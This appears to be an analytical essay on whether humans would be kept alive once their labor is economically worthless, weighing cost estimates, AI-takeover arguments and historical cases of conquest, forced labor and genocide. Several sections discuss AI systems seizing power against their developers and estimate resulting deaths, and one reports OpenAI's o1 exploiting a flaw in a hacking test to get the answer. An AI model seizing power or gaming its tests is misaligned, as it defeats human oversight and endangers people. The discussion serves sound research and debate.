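Historians could test the shared-law argument by looking at what happened to other owners after a state dispossessed a minority. If interest rates rose, land prices fell or investors left, the powerful had a selfish reason to respect everyone's property. If the majority kept lending and building as before, the law protected members of the minority only as long as others chose to include them.

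The best way to test whether votes protect people would be to compare groups that lost their economic value at about the same time, some with the vote and some without. In mining towns where the mines have closed, researchers might be able to compare citizens with foreign workers who had done the same jobs. Both groups would have worked and paid taxes, so a large difference in how the state treated them afterwards would suggest that citizenship and votes mattered more than past work. However, most adults in the country would still have jobs. A harder test will come if labor's share of income keeps falling. If governments then collect more revenue from capital and keep paying people without work, including those with no working relatives, that would be the strongest evidence that law and ownership can protect people whose labor is no longer needed.

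## The view that people will be cheap to keep and kept by choice

People with no job, property or vote could still live if those in power chose to support them. Past rulers could not have done this for most of their subjects, because those subjects produced nearly everything there was to give. Some writers expect people to survive after their labor is no longer needed, because a ruler with an enormous income from machines could support them all with a tiny part of it, and would do so even if he cared about them only slightly.

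### The cost of supporting everyone

The line for extreme poverty is $3 per person per day, according to the World Bank's *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025). These are international dollars, which adjust for the fact that a dollar buys more in some countries than in others. At that level, supporting everyone alive would cost

8.2 billion people × $3 × 365 days ≈ $9 trillion a year

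World output in 2021 was $152.4 trillion on the same price basis, as the World Bank's *ICP 2021* reports, so the bill would come to 5.9 percent of it. Output has grown since, and the share today is probably closer to 5 percent. (At market exchange rates world output is a smaller number, but dividing by it would mix two kinds of dollars and overstate the cost.)

The bank calls the $3 line "an extremely low bar", according to the news site Nukta, and sets higher lines for countries that are less poor.

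| Standard of living | Per person per day | Yearly cost for everyone | Share of 2021 world output | Share if output were ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme poverty line | $3.00 | $9.0 trillion | 5.9% | 0.6% |
| Line for lower-middle-income countries | $4.20 | $12.6 trillion | 8.2% | 0.8% |
| Line for upper-middle-income countries | $8.30 | $24.8 trillion | 16.3% | 1.6% |

In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander assumes much faster growth. If the economy grew a hundredfold, redistributing 1 percent of it would keep people as well off as they are now. If machines spread through the solar system and the economy grew a millionfold, 0.0001 percent would be enough. Americans already redistribute about 2 percent of income through charity and 25 percent through government, so he expects people to redistribute enough. He warns that those who lose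 their jobs first may have a very bad time before the growth arrives.

*By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* includes a similar calculation for private giving. American billionaires' wealth would have to double 16 times before 1 percent of it could give everyone on Earth $500,000. If it doubled every six months, that would take eight years. But the essay measures wealth by what it buys for human needs. This matters because an economy could grow a thousandfold in computing power without making food or housing any cheaper.

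### Motives that do not depend on labor

A ruler's relatives are probably the safest people, but there are few of them. If 10,000 people owned all the machines and each supported 100 relatives out of family feeling, they would keep a million people alive, or about one in 8,000 of the world's current population.

Religious duties reach further. Islam requires Muslims above a minimum level of wealth to give 2.5 percent of most of their savings each year, mainly to the poor, whether or not the recipients can work. In a much richer economy, gifts on that scale would amply support the poor. However, believers often give mostly to others of their own faith, and rulers have expelled people because of their religion. Edward I expelled England's Jews, who might have been able to stay if they had become Christians.

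Rich people also give to be admired. In Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (2026), Alexander joked that well-off readers who feared ending up under an AI oligarchy would at worst own a moon in one of Dario Amodei's galaxies, because Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has pledged to give away 10 percent of his wealth. Alexander later thought he had got the tone wrong, but the arithmetic is sound. Someone who received 1 percent of the income of an economy a hundred times larger than today's could support everyone at $3 a day with a tenth of that income. This would cover people's upkeep but would not stop a less generous owner from taking their land.

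A dislike of killing does more to prevent massacres than to prevent neglect. A ruler who could never order troops to fire on a crowd might still cut a food program without picturing anyone who depended on it. Reluctance to kill would therefore protect a village that grows its own food better than a city household that has no wages and depends on aid.

If an AI system ruled, whether it kept people alive would depend on what it had learned to value in training. Developers train these systems on human writing, most of which treats killing as wrong, and then reward them for being helpful and refusing to do harm. Researchers disagree about whether this makes a system care about people or only teaches it to behave as though it did.

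### The small-cost objection

Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) argues against the idea that a superintelligence would leave people alone because the solar system has plenty of room. Suppose AI systems surround the Sun with solar collectors. Leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight would mean giving up about 0.000000045 percent of the Sun's energy. The same fraction of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, and Arnault will not send you $77 just because he can afford to. If he did send it, his reason for wanting to would explain the gift far better than his wealth would.

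Random generosity would not help either, because Arnault could make only about two billion gifts of $77 before running out of money, and he could spend it on far more things than that. People also could not trade their work for the sunlight if machines could make more from the same light.

The argument depends on at least one AI system wanting all the sunlight. Yudkowsky expects one because companies profit from ambitious systems. A company whose AI went off to live in the woods with a small solar panel would count it as a failure and build another. He also cites a 2024 hacking test of OpenAI's o1, in which the program o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test setup, started a new copy of the program and had it output the answer. This is decent evidence that training on hard problems makes a system persistent at its assigned task, but much weaker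 evidence that the system will want unlimited resources.

Yudkowsky does not dispute that keeping people alive would take few resources. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so everyone together would need about 800 gigawatts, roughly five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth. He argues that a ruler's choice to keep people alive would depend on whether the ruler cared about them, not on how much energy the solar system could supply.

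In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt offers some guesses about how AI systems would treat people after seizing power against their developers' wishes. He thinks keeping people alive would probably delay such a system's industrial expansion by less than a month, causing it to lose less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. He thinks it about 85 percent likely that the system would have some small motive to accept that delay, either because it values people or because others who do, perhaps aliens it might meet, would make the delay worthwhile.

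He allows a 20 percent chance that a small motive would not be enough. The system might be too impatient to accept even a month's delay, several systems might be competing too closely for any to slow down, or a system might never act on such a minor priority. That leaves about a 70 percent chance that a small motive exists and is enough. Keeping people mainly requires a one-time delay rather than upkeep every year, so patience protects them here, although it did not protect the household without work.

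A slight preference for keeping people alive also wouldn't stop a system from killing them to win power. Overall, Greenblatt expects about half of all people to die after such a takeover, with a 25 percent chance of extinction. He calls these "low-effort notes". A reader who accepted most of his reasoning put the chance that an AI would care about people even slightly at no more than 10 to 15 percent. The reader argued that if developers had managed to make an AI care about people, it would probably not have seized power. That conclusion seems hasty, since a system could care a little about people and much more about something else.

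Whether a ruler spares people depends on the form of its care for them as well as the strength. A ruler willing to give up a billionth of whatever it has can always leave Earth its sunlight, which is less than half a billionth of the Sun's output. But if the ruler is willing to give up at most 100 units a year, it will take the sunlight as soon as it is worth 101. Nate Soares makes a related point in *But why would the AI kill us?* Many of the horses that outlived their economic use did so because some people enjoy having them around. To survive in the same way, people would have to please an AI system more than anything else it could build from the same materials.

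Experiments on current systems could shift opinion somewhat. If AI systems regularly gave up part of their goals to spare people who could neither reward them nor find out, even in situations unlike their training, Greenblatt's 85 percent would look more plausible. If they did so only when they seemed to treat the situation as a test, that estimate would look too high. Yudkowsky would probably discount the encouraging result, because a far more capable system would have options that the tested systems lacked.

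### Competition for land and energy

Duvenaud's objection applies even to a ruler who is willing to pay, because the price may rise. The $9 trillion figure assumes today's prices for food, housing and energy. More generally,

share of output = number of people × price of upkeep / output

If output grows tenfold and the price of upkeep triples relative to other goods, supporting everyone at the $3 standard takes 1.8 percent of output, compared with 0.6 percent if the relative price stays the same. If the price also rises tenfold, upkeep takes the same share of output as it did before the growth. If it rises thirtyfold, the share reaches almost 18 percent.

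There are physical reasons to expect the cost of keeping people to rise somewhat. Solar panels turn around 20 percent of sunlight into electricity, while crops store well under 1 percent of it as food. Even if crops stored 0.5 percent, a generous estimate, a field that feeds one person could supply machines with 4,000 watts, or 40 times what that person's body uses. A shortage of sunlight might not come for some time. People now use roughly 20 trillion watts, and about 170,000 trillion watts of sunlight reach Earth, so energy use could double about 13 times before matching it. That would take about 13 years at one doubling a year. If machines could collect the Sun's whole output, energy use could double another 31 times.

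In the full interview for 80,000 Hours, Wiblin objected by asking why machines would bother to push people off the Earth when so much is available in space. He expected that people would by then have secured an agreement giving them part of the planet permanently. Duvenaud asked who could make that agreement. He compared people to monkeys in a jungle next to a growing city. A single government might value the monkeys and protect their forest. But if the city grows one household at a time, somebody eventually lives beside the last trees and wants them for his children. The forest may be a trivial part of the region's land, but it could double that household's plot.

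Ownership would protect people only partly. Duvenaud points out that property taxes already push some old people out of large houses and make room for families. Suppose a family earns 2,000 a year and owns an acre worth 10,000, on which it pays a 1 percent tax of 100. If demand from data centers doubles the price of land every five years, after 25 years the acre is worth 320,000 and the tax is 3,200, more than the family's income, so it has to sell. The family would then be rich, but any other acre would cost as much. Without the tax, it could have stayed, because its land would have gained value along with the things it needed. Rising prices are more dangerous for people who own no land, or whose ruler taxes or seizes their land, than for secure landowners.

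Duvenaud concludes that only strong global coordination could keep people safe permanently, but this also frightens him because a bad arrangement might last forever too. Wiblin suggests that AI could make agreements easier to keep, for instance if every side could inspect the system that enforced them. Duvenaud agrees, but wonders whether people would still have enough influence to shape the agreement by the time such systems existed. He also concedes that supporting people may take very few resources.

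### Foreign aid as a test

Rich countries rarely need the labor of the people they help abroad, so foreign aid is a fair test of how much people will give when they get little back. About one person in ten lives on less than $3 a day, according to the World Bank's *Measuring Poverty*. Sherwood News reports that this was 808 million people in 2025. Giving each of them the full $3 would cost about $885 billion a year, or 0.6 percent of world output in 2021, which the world could already afford but has not paid. Supporting everyone at $3 a day would take the same share of an economy ten times larger.

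Part of the explanation is that wars and corrupt officials stop money from reaching people. Most of the very poor also have some income of their own, so donors may assume they will survive. But donors give much less than 0.6 percent. Official aid was $174.3 billion in 2025, or 0.26 percent of the donor countries' national income, according to OECD (2026). It fell 23.1 percent from the year before, the largest drop on record, and US aid fell 56.9 percent. Only Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden gave more than the United Nations target of 0.7 percent.

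On a slightly different measure, OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near‑term* (2026) projects that aid will fall another 6.9 percent in 2026, to 0.23 percent of national income, and to 0.21 percent by 2028. Health aid is set to shrink by 29 to 46 percent between 2024 and 2026, and money for malaria control by up to 60 percent. Malawi, where foreign money covers about 60 percent of health spending, is on course to lose half its health aid.

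Researchers have estimated the deaths in two main ways. In a 2025 *Lancet* paper, Cavalcanti and colleagues compared death rates across 133 countries that received different amounts from the US aid agency USAID, adjusting for income, health care and other differences. They linked USAID's spending to about 91 million fewer deaths between 2001 and 2021, then used a simulation to project more than 14 million extra deaths by 2030 if the cuts continued. Charles Kenny and Justin Sandefur of the Center for Global Development instead divided spending on each type of program by published estimates of what it costs to save a life. They concluded that US aid had been saving roughly 3.3 million lives a year.

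Neither method counts actual deaths since the cuts. The first could overstate the effect of aid by including improvements that had other causes, and the second assumes that government programs work about as well as the ones researchers studied. Both also depend on assumptions about how much of the lost money others will replace. Even if the true toll is much smaller than estimated, donors have let people die whom they could have saved cheaply, and most of those donors bore them no ill will. This supports Yudkowsky's argument even for human rulers.

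The same estimates imply that donors kept tens of millions of people alive for two decades. Aid also grew in hard times, by 38 percent across the oil shocks of 1973 to 1979 and by 15 percent during the first two years of the COVID-19 pandemic. George W. Bush's HIV program, which many evangelical Christians supported, has paid to treat millions of people, most of them in Africa, who could offer the United States very little in return. Bill Gates announced in 2025 that his foundation would spend $200 billion over two decades, largely on the health of the world's poor, and then close.

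Some aid serves the donors. Aid has fallen three years in a row only once before, just after the Cold War, when rich countries no longer had to compete with the Soviet Union for allies. In 2025, Ukraine received $44.9 billion, including money from European Union institutions, which was more than donor countries gave directly to all of sub-Saharan Africa. So the 0.26 percent figure probably overstates what governments give out of goodwill, though it leaves out private charity.

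Even a small share of output would support everyone if the economy grew large enough. If the whole world gave away 0.26 percent of its output, and all of it went on upkeep at today's prices, output would have to grow about 23-fold to give everyone $3 a day, or 28-fold at 0.21 percent. The hopeful view would gain a lot of support if AI quickly raised donors' incomes and their giving at least kept pace, including to countries whose workers were no longer needed. If donors grew much richer while the share they gave kept falling, it would be hard to keep assuming that wealth makes people generous enough. Countries do far more for their own retirees than for foreigners, so foreign aid may be too pessimistic a guide to how they would treat citizens out of work.

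### Bare survival and a good life

A ruler who wanted only to keep people alive could do it with very few resources and give them very poor lives. Greenblatt notes that an AI system with a slight preference for human survival might let its industry boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter. It might also scan their brains and run them as software, which he thinks could take a trillionth of its resources or less. Preserving Earth as a place to live would take more than either, though probably still under a billionth.

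Yudkowsky and Soares think even an AI that cared about people's wishes would probably get them wrong. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists some of the ways. An AI could grant any wish, including one for the end of humanity. It could hold people to the values of the 2020s forever, or decide that nematodes count as people and build a paradise for them. An AI that liked humans might still want to edit them, just as humans who love nature might edit out its parasites. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, since they doubt that an AI would care even this much. The list is good evidence that slight caring can go wrong, but it gives little idea of how often it would.

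Human rulers would at least know what food, health and family mean to people, but they could still attach conditions to their support. Duvenaud and Wiblin agree that a guaranteed income could not last if people had as many children as they liked, because each child would add to the cost without adding to the income. If the population doubled every 30 years, it would be about 1,000 times larger after three centuries. Supporting everyone at $3 a day each would then cost six times the economy's output, even if the economy had grown to ten times today's size. A ruler who paid for everyone would eventually have a reason to decide who could have children.

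## Did survival follow the value of labor? Conquest, colonies and forced labor

Nobody has yet ruled a country that had no use for human work, so there is no direct test of whether people would survive in one. But many rulers have controlled people whose work was worth far more in one place than in another, or whose work suddenly gained or lost value. These cases can test two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that valuable labor was enough to protect people. If so, these rulers should have spared everyone whose work they could use. The second is that people were protected only if their labor was valuable, in which case those whose work nobody wanted should have died or lost their homes.

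### The tribute of a ruined city

In 428 BC, Mytilene, the chief city on the island of Lesbos, revolted against Athens. The Athenians captured it the next year, voted to kill all its adult men and enslave the women and children, and sent a ship with the order. By the next day many Athenians thought the decision monstrous, and they debated it again.

Cleon, the politician who had won the first vote, wanted it to stand. His opponent Diodotus told the assembly that it was not a court and should ask only what was useful to Athens. He argued that a rebel city would surrender while it could still pay an indemnity and future tribute, provided it expected mercy. If it expected a massacre, it would hold out to the end, and Athens would pay for a long siege only to capture a ruined city that brought in no revenue.

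Cleon was also thinking of the tribute. If rebels risked little by failing, he said, every ally would revolt on a slight pretext, and Athens would spend lives and money recovering ruined cities. Both men wanted to protect the revenue, so its value could not settle their argument, which was about how to prevent revolts. Diodotus doubted that any penalty deters people who expect to win. He also thought the common people in the allied cities favored Athens, and would stop favoring it if it killed them along with the nobles who had led the revolt.

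Thucydides reports in *History of the Peloponnesian War* that the show of hands was almost equal, but Diodotus won. A second ship, which left about a day and a night after the first, arrived just as the Athenian commander was preparing to carry out the original order. Athens still executed more than a thousand men as leaders of the revolt, though one modern editor suspects that the number is a copying error for thirty. The Athenians divided most of the island into 3,000 lots, reserved 300 for the gods and assigned the rest to their own citizens. The Lesbians went on farming the land and paid a rent of two minae per lot. The rent from the 2,700 Athenian lots came to 90 talents a year, compared with the roughly 600 that Athens was collecting from all its allies when the war began.

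The people of Lesbos were therefore worth a lot to Athens alive, but they had been worth just as much on the day of the first vote. Overnight, the voters had come to feel pity or shame. Diodotus may have avoided appealing to either feeling because Cleon had just warned against them. Thucydides also admitted that he wrote speeches partly by working out what the occasion called for. The debate is good evidence that Athenians took the argument from revenue seriously, but weaker evidence that this argument saved Mytilene.

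The same argument failed eleven years later on the island of Melos, which wanted to stay neutral. In Thucydides' version of the talks, the Athenian envoys said that "we should gain by not destroying you." The Melians refused to submit, and Thucydides records that after a siege the Athenians killed the grown men, sold the women and children as slaves, and sent 500 colonists to live there. The women and children lived because buyers wanted their labor. The men were probably the island's strongest workers and could have paid rent as the Lesbians did, but they were also the most able to rebel, and colonists could farm in their place.

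### Pasture or taxes in north China

When Ögedei became khan of the Mongols in 1229, his armies held much of north China, and years of war had wrecked it. De Rachewiltz (1960), in *Sino-Mongol culture contacts in the XIII century*, describes a faction at court, led by Begder, that wanted to annihilate the population and turn the land into pasture. Yelü Chucai, an adviser whose family had served the dynasty the Mongols were fighting, countered with a promise of revenue. According to Sletneva (2022), in *Yelü Chucai's Movement in the Mongolian Court Described in Yuanshi*, he promised 500,000 liang of silver (about 19 metric tons), 80,000 pieces of silk and over 400,000 shi of grain (about 29,000 metric tons) a year. Officials registered about 1.04 million households a few years later, so this came to roughly 18 grams of silver and 28 kilos of grain per household.

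The promise impressed the court because the khan's storehouses were empty. Chinese farmers had gone on producing, but the commanders who controlled each district kept whatever they took, so the farmers' output had some value for the commanders and almost none for Ögedei. Yelü Chucai raised Ögedei's share of it by setting up tax offices in ten districts. He staffed them with officials who had defected from the enemy dynasty and made them answer to the court instead of the army. In September 1231 they laid the silver, the silk and the grain registers before Ögedei. The amounts matched the promise, and Ögedei put Yelü Chucai at the head of his secretariat that same day.

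Two years later the city of Kaifeng was about to surrender. Mongol custom was to kill everyone in a city that had resisted, and the general Subutai asked permission to do so. Yelü Chucai objected that land was of no use without people. Ögedei hesitated, and agreed to spare the city only after a second appeal, on the grounds that the makers of bows, armor and jewelry had all gathered there, along with the rich. He still excluded the defeated imperial clan from the pardon. In this account, the khan was persuaded by particular skills and wealth rather than by the general value of a population. Mongol armies had already done something similar at Merv in Central Asia in 1221. According to the Persian historian Juvayni, they spared 400 artisans and some children and killed the rest.

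The evidence for Yelü Chucai's part in this is not strong. Most of it goes back to an inscription of 1267 by Song Zizhen, who had known him. The Persian historians and the Mongols' own *Secret History* never mention him, and the historian Wilhelm Barthold suspected that Chinese writers had exaggerated his importance. Humble (2018), in *Biographical rhetorics*, found that the fourteenth-century compilers of the official history edited his biography and others to present government by officials as morally good and rival methods as bad. They also liked vivid contrasts between ideal and deviant conduct, and the story of a wise minister talking barbarians out of a massacre fits that preference closely enough to raise suspicion. Another story about him, discussed in History Today's *Chinggis Khan versus the Unicorn*, has a talking one-horned animal advise Genghis Khan to go home and Yelü Chucai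 explain what it means.

The tax reforms are easier to believe than the speeches. It is much less certain that Begder's plan ever came close to adoption. Killing the people of north China would have occupied an army that was still at war, and no figure for the pasture's value survives. The Mongols did take large tracts of land for grazing without depopulating the country.

Their value as taxpayers also did little to improve people's lives. The Mongol court doubled the silver quota after it conquered Henan in 1233 and 1234. Song Zizhen wrote that four or five in ten registered households had fled by 1238. Ögedei then let the merchant Abd al-Rahman collect the taxes in return for doubling them again.

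### Soldiers who wanted the loot

Ögedei wanted revenue, while Subutai's men wanted revenge and plunder. Smith and Gray (2025), in *Enemy Through the Gates*, studied such conflicts between rulers and troops in cities that armies captured across Europe and Asia between AD 1 and 1799. They found that the mobility of the troops predicted plunder, whether or not their ruler had settled down. The mobility of a people as a whole did not, although by the logic of Olson's stationary bandit, peoples on the move should have plundered most.

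Their explanation is that cavalry could desert more easily than infantry. A horseman whose ruler forbade looting could ride off and serve a rival, while a foot soldier who deserted was easier to catch and less useful to a new ruler. Tughril, who founded the Seljuk Empire in the eleventh century, wanted to tax the cities of the Near East, but his nomad followers claimed a right to loot them.

Suppose a captured city would pay its new ruler 40 a year. With a discount factor of 0.9, those payments have a present value of 400, while the soldiers could get only 100 by looting the city. The ruler would gain by paying them 100 to leave it alone, but he has only the first year's 40 to offer. Soldiers who may be serving someone else by spring have little reason to wait for the rest, so they loot and burn the city even though it is worth four times as much intact.

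*Barbarians Through the Gate* (2024), an earlier draft of the study, covers 820 captures up to the year 1500 and helps show how firm the result is. In the roughly 360 to 390 cases with enough information, armies that relied on mobile troops were about 27 percentage points more likely to destroy much of a city, after allowing for region, century and terrain. For plunder, the difference is 26 points when implied looting is counted, but only 9 points, which could be chance, when the sources must report it explicitly. About three-quarters of the cities were in Europe or the Middle East, so the draft offers little evidence about China.

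Smith and Gray measured looting and destruction, not deaths, and had no measure of how productive the inhabitants were, so their study can't show how much protection productive people had. It does show a common way to lose that protection, which is to be attacked by people who would not be collecting the taxes afterward. Even Mehmed II, who wanted Constantinople for his capital, let his troops loot and kill there within limits in 1453, and then had to bring in people from elsewhere to repopulate it.

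### Colonies that wanted workers and frontiers that wanted land

European colonizers valued some peoples for their labor and others mainly for their land. The historian Patrick Wolfe's *Land, Labor, and Difference* compares African Americans, Native Americans, Afro-Brazilians and Australian Aborigines, and connects how colonizers defined each group with what they wanted from it. In the United States, the child of an enslaved mother was a slave, and later any known African ancestry made a person Black, which added to the labor force. But officials treated people of mixed Native American descent as less Indian with each generation, which reduced the number of people with a claim to land.

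Wolfe (2006), in *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native*, called settler colonialism "inherently eliminatory but not invariably genocidal." Settlers needed Indigenous societies gone from the land, which they could achieve by killing people, forcing them to move, as the United States did to the Cherokee, or absorbing their children into settler society. The theory predicts that settlers will use some of these methods, but it is much less help in predicting when they will kill.

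The South African historian Mohamed Adhikari argues that hunter-gatherers were in most danger where they met farmers who raised livestock for the market, because sheep and cattle need much land but few workers. On the Cape frontier in the eighteenth century, Dutch-speaking farmers employed many Khoikhoi, who were already herders, but sent armed parties against San hunters. The colonial government approved the extermination of the San in 1777, and official returns recorded about 2,500 killed and around 650 captured in the decade to 1795. The captives were mostly women and children, whom farmers put to work. In Tasmania, where convicts did the settlers' labor, killing, disease and exile reduced the Aboriginal population from several thousand in 1803 to around 200 by the mid-1830s.

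These peoples differed in more than the value of their labor. Hunter-gatherers lived in small groups, had no state to negotiate for them and often killed the farmers' animals. The peoples whose work colonizers wanted most, as in India and Java, were usually dense farming populations that no colonial army could have wiped out. Disease also killed enormous numbers of people, regardless of what anyone wanted. Whether colonizers wanted land or labor fits the broad pattern of survival, but so does population size.

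German South West Africa, now Namibia, is a clearer test because officials knew Herero labor was valuable and argued about it while the killing was going on. The Herero rebelled in January 1904. Governor Theodor Leutwein wrote that destroying them would be a serious economic mistake, since the colony needed them as herders and workers. Berlin gave the military command to General Lothar von Trotha, who drove the Herero into the desert and in October ordered his men to shoot any who remained in German territory. The government canceled the order in December and put the survivors into forced labor camps, where about 45 percent of Herero and Nama prisoners had died by early 1907, according to the army's own count. Perhaps 80,000 Herero had lived in the colony before the war, and a count in 1911 found about 15,000.

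Aboriginal workers on the cattle stations of northern Australia survived after demand for their labor fell. For decades, station owners had given rations to whole Aboriginal camps in return for very cheap labor. In 1966 an arbitration commission ruled that Aboriginal stockmen in the Northern Territory must receive the same award wages as others, starting in December 1968. Owners dismissed many of them, and families who had lived on that land since before the cattle came moved to towns and government settlements. Helicopters and fencing were also reducing the need for stockmen. The workers lost their homes and occupations, but the state paid them benefits and nobody proposed to kill them, although their grandparents had faced massacres in the same region.

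### Kelp and emigration

Landlords in the Scottish Highlands and Islands changed their minds about their tenants within about twenty years. The tenants burned seaweed to make kelp, an ash used to make soap and glass. The wars with France cut off a better Spanish substitute, and around 1810 kelp sold for about £20 a ton. Tenants received £2 or £3 of that for cutting, drying and burning the seaweed, and the landlord took much of the rest. Landlords divided farms into plots too small to live on, so that families would have to make kelp to pay the rent.

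In those years landlords feared losing their workers to North America. They lobbied for the Passenger Vessels Act of 1803, which required emigrant ships to carry fewer people and more food. The ships were dangerous, and some supporters probably did want to protect the passengers. But the act raised the fare far beyond what most tenants could pay.

After the war, imports returned and the government cut duties on the substitutes. By the early 1830s kelp sold for less than £5 a ton. Landlords began asking Parliament to help pay for emigration, and Parliament repealed the passenger law in 1827. The owner of the island of Rum had already shipped about 300 people to Nova Scotia in 1826 and let the island to a sheep farmer. When blight began destroying the potato crop in 1846, some landlords spent heavily on food, while others cleared their estates. Colonel John Gordon, who owned South Uist and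 Barra, sent nearly 3,000 people to Canada between 1848 and 1851, and witnesses described his agents forcing some of them aboard.

The collapse of kelp explains only part of this. Sheep farmers offered higher and steadier rents, the population had grown, and many old landowning families were bankrupt. In terms of the inequality, the tenants' output fell while the gain from using their land otherwise rose, and either change could have been enough. But the British state would have hanged landlords who murdered their tenants, Canada was accepting immigrants, and charities and the government organized famine relief. Far fewer people starved than in Ireland, and most of the families whom landlords no longer wanted survived, many of them across the Atlantic.

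### Who pays for a dead worker

Employers can badly need labor and still not care whether the laborers live. After the Civil War, Southern states leased prisoners, most of them Black, to railroads, mines and plantations. Mississippi recorded 126 deaths among its 735 Black convicts in 1882, or 17 percent. Alabama officials reported in 1870 that more than 40 percent of their convicts had died. The death rate in Northern prisons was usually one or two percent.

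Enslaved people had died at a lower rate than leased convicts. Historians estimate that about 3 percent of enslaved Americans died each year in the decades before the Civil War, and a large share of those deaths were of small children. The rate among working-age adults, who are the fairer comparison with convicts, was lower. Convicts often did the same work in the same climate, and some of the men who leased them had owned slaves. But a healthy field hand cost $1,000 or more in the 1850s, while Georgia leased its first hundred convicts to a railroad in 1868 for $25 each for the year.

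Suppose that better food and shelter cost $30 a year per worker and lower the yearly risk of death by 5 percentage points. An owner who would lose $1,000 if a worker died saves $50 a year on average, which is more than the $30 cost. A company that leases a convict and would lose at most the $25 lease saves no more than $1.25, so it would lose money by paying for better care. A Southerner made this point at a national conference on prisons and charities in 1883. He said that before the Civil War an owner could afford to look after a good worker, but that nobody owned the convicts: "One dies, get another."

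Some employers gave dangerous work to free laborers because the injury or death of a slave was a financial loss to the owner. Frederick Law Olmsted, who traveled through the South in the 1850s, watched a crew load cotton onto an Alabama riverboat. Enslaved workers were at the top of the chute and Irishmen at the bottom, where the bales came down hard. A ship's officer told him that the slaves were worth too much to risk.

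Ownership did not protect people when replacements were cheap. Slave ships landed roughly 2.3 million Africans in the British Caribbean, yet only about 665,000 enslaved people were living there when slavery ended in 1834. Ships brought fewer than 400,000 to what became the United States, where almost 4 million people were enslaved in 1860. Sugar was deadlier to grow than cotton or tobacco, and tropical disease killed many people, so cheap replacement is only part of the explanation. But planters openly debated whether it was cheaper to buy new workers or to raise children, and many chose to buy while the slave trade continued.

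Leased convicts also differed from slaves in ways unrelated to price. Companies sent many of them to coal mines and swamps, they arrived from filthy county jails, and the public saw them as criminals. Still, the comparison isolates the value of labor better than most. The companies wanted the work as much as any planter had, yet the convicts died at many times the rate slaves had. A ruler loses a worker's whole output only if nobody else can take the worker's place, so the cost of replacing workers is what protects them, and that cost can be small even when their work is valuable.

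### Prisoners, Jews and disabled people under Nazi rule

Germany captured about 3.35 million Soviet soldiers in 1941, and about 2 million of them had died by February 1942. Most starved, froze or died of disease in open camps, and German units shot many others. German leaders expected to win within months and had planned to feed their army from Soviet farmland at the expense of the people there, so they saw prisoners mainly as more people to feed. In November 1941 Eduard Wagner, the army's quartermaster general, told officers that prisoners who did not work would have to starve.

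With the war lasting longer than planned and German industry short of workers, Hitler approved the large-scale use of Soviet prisoners as labor on October 31, 1941. But most of the surviving prisoners were too weak to work, and hundreds of thousands more died that winter. In February 1942 Werner Mansfeld, a senior labor official, complained that there would have been no labor shortage if Germany had decided in time to use the prisoners.

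Rations improved and death rates fell from the spring of 1942. About 3.3 million of some 5.7 million Soviet prisoners died during the whole war, about 1.3 million of them after February 1942. The Germans held around 3.7 million at some point in that later period, ignoring releases and escapes. On these rough figures, 60 percent died in the first eight months and 35 percent over the next three years. Warmer weather, smaller numbers of new prisoners and the deaths of the weakest would have lowered the rate in any case. The need for labor probably saved many lives too, since officials gave it as their reason for feeding prisoners better. But only about 4 percent of British and American prisoners died in German captivity, so the Germans still treated Soviet prisoners as far more expendable, even when they needed their labor.

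The murder of Europe's Jews went on even where German officials wanted their labor. In November 1941 Hinrich Lohse, who governed the occupied Baltic region, asked his ministry in Berlin whether he should kill all the Jews there regardless of economic interests, such as the army's need for skilled workers. The ministry replied in December that economic considerations should not count. In September 1942 Curt von Gienanth, the army commander in occupied Poland, warned that removing Jewish workers would badly damage war production, and asked for a delay until others could replace them. He soon lost his post. Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, agreed to keep some Jewish workers in camps under his own control, but wrote that they too would disappear one day. On November 3 and 4, 1943, German units shot about 42,000 Jewish laborers at camps in the Lublin district.

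Some people were kept alive longer because their labor was useful. The Łódź ghetto made uniforms and other goods for the German army and lasted longer than any other large ghetto in Poland. The Germans deported most of its remaining inhabitants to Auschwitz in August 1944. At Auschwitz, doctors sent most children, mothers of small children and old people straight to the gas chambers and kept some of the others to work. The people kept to work made up a large share of the camp's survivors, because the war ended before the Germans had killed them all. They could hardly have survived without being able to work, but being able to work did not guarantee survival.

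Of the cases here, the Nazi killing of disabled people most closely matches the fear of what happens to the unproductive. Between January 1940 and August 1941, a program that historians call T4 gassed about 70,000 patients from German and Austrian institutions. Staff recorded on a form what work each patient could do. Historians who analyzed surviving files found that ability to work was the most important factor in who lived, though the program killed Jewish patients regardless of it. One of the program's statisticians calculated that 70,273 deaths would save 885 million Reichsmarks over ten years, or about 1,260 a year per person.

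Money cannot be the full explanation. Other governments, some much poorer than Germany's, also paid for asylums in the 1930s and did not gas the patients. Germany's doctors and officials had absorbed decades of argument that such lives had negative worth, and the savings mattered to them because they had already stopped valuing the patients' lives. The war also created a demand for hospital beds.

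### Sufficient, necessary or neither

Sorting the cases by whether those in control wanted people's work leaves no box empty.

| | Work wanted | Work not wanted, or hardly |
|---|---|---|
| Most lived | North China under Ögedei; Lesbos; enslaved people in the US | Highland tenants after the fall of kelp; Aboriginal station workers after 1968 |
| Many or most died | The men of Melos; Herero; leased convicts; Jewish workers | San; Aboriginal Tasmanians; Soviet prisoners in 1941; patients in German institutions |

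Valuable labor was therefore neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for a population's survival. The table cannot show which combination of labor value and survival was most common, because historians write more about massacres than about villages that a ruler taxed for centuries without considering an alternative. Statistical studies of mass killings since 1955 provide better evidence on that question, though few rulers in that period lived by direct conquest.

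Cases in which the same people's work changed in value are more informative. When kelp prices fell, landlords began shipping out tenants they had previously tried to keep. When Germany needed workers, the death rate among Soviet prisoners fell. When station labor became expensive, owners sent families away. Each time, treatment changed in the direction that Olson and Drago and Laine would expect, although something else was always changing too. The value of labor therefore does influence how rulers treat people, but the evidence that losing that value leads to death is weaker.

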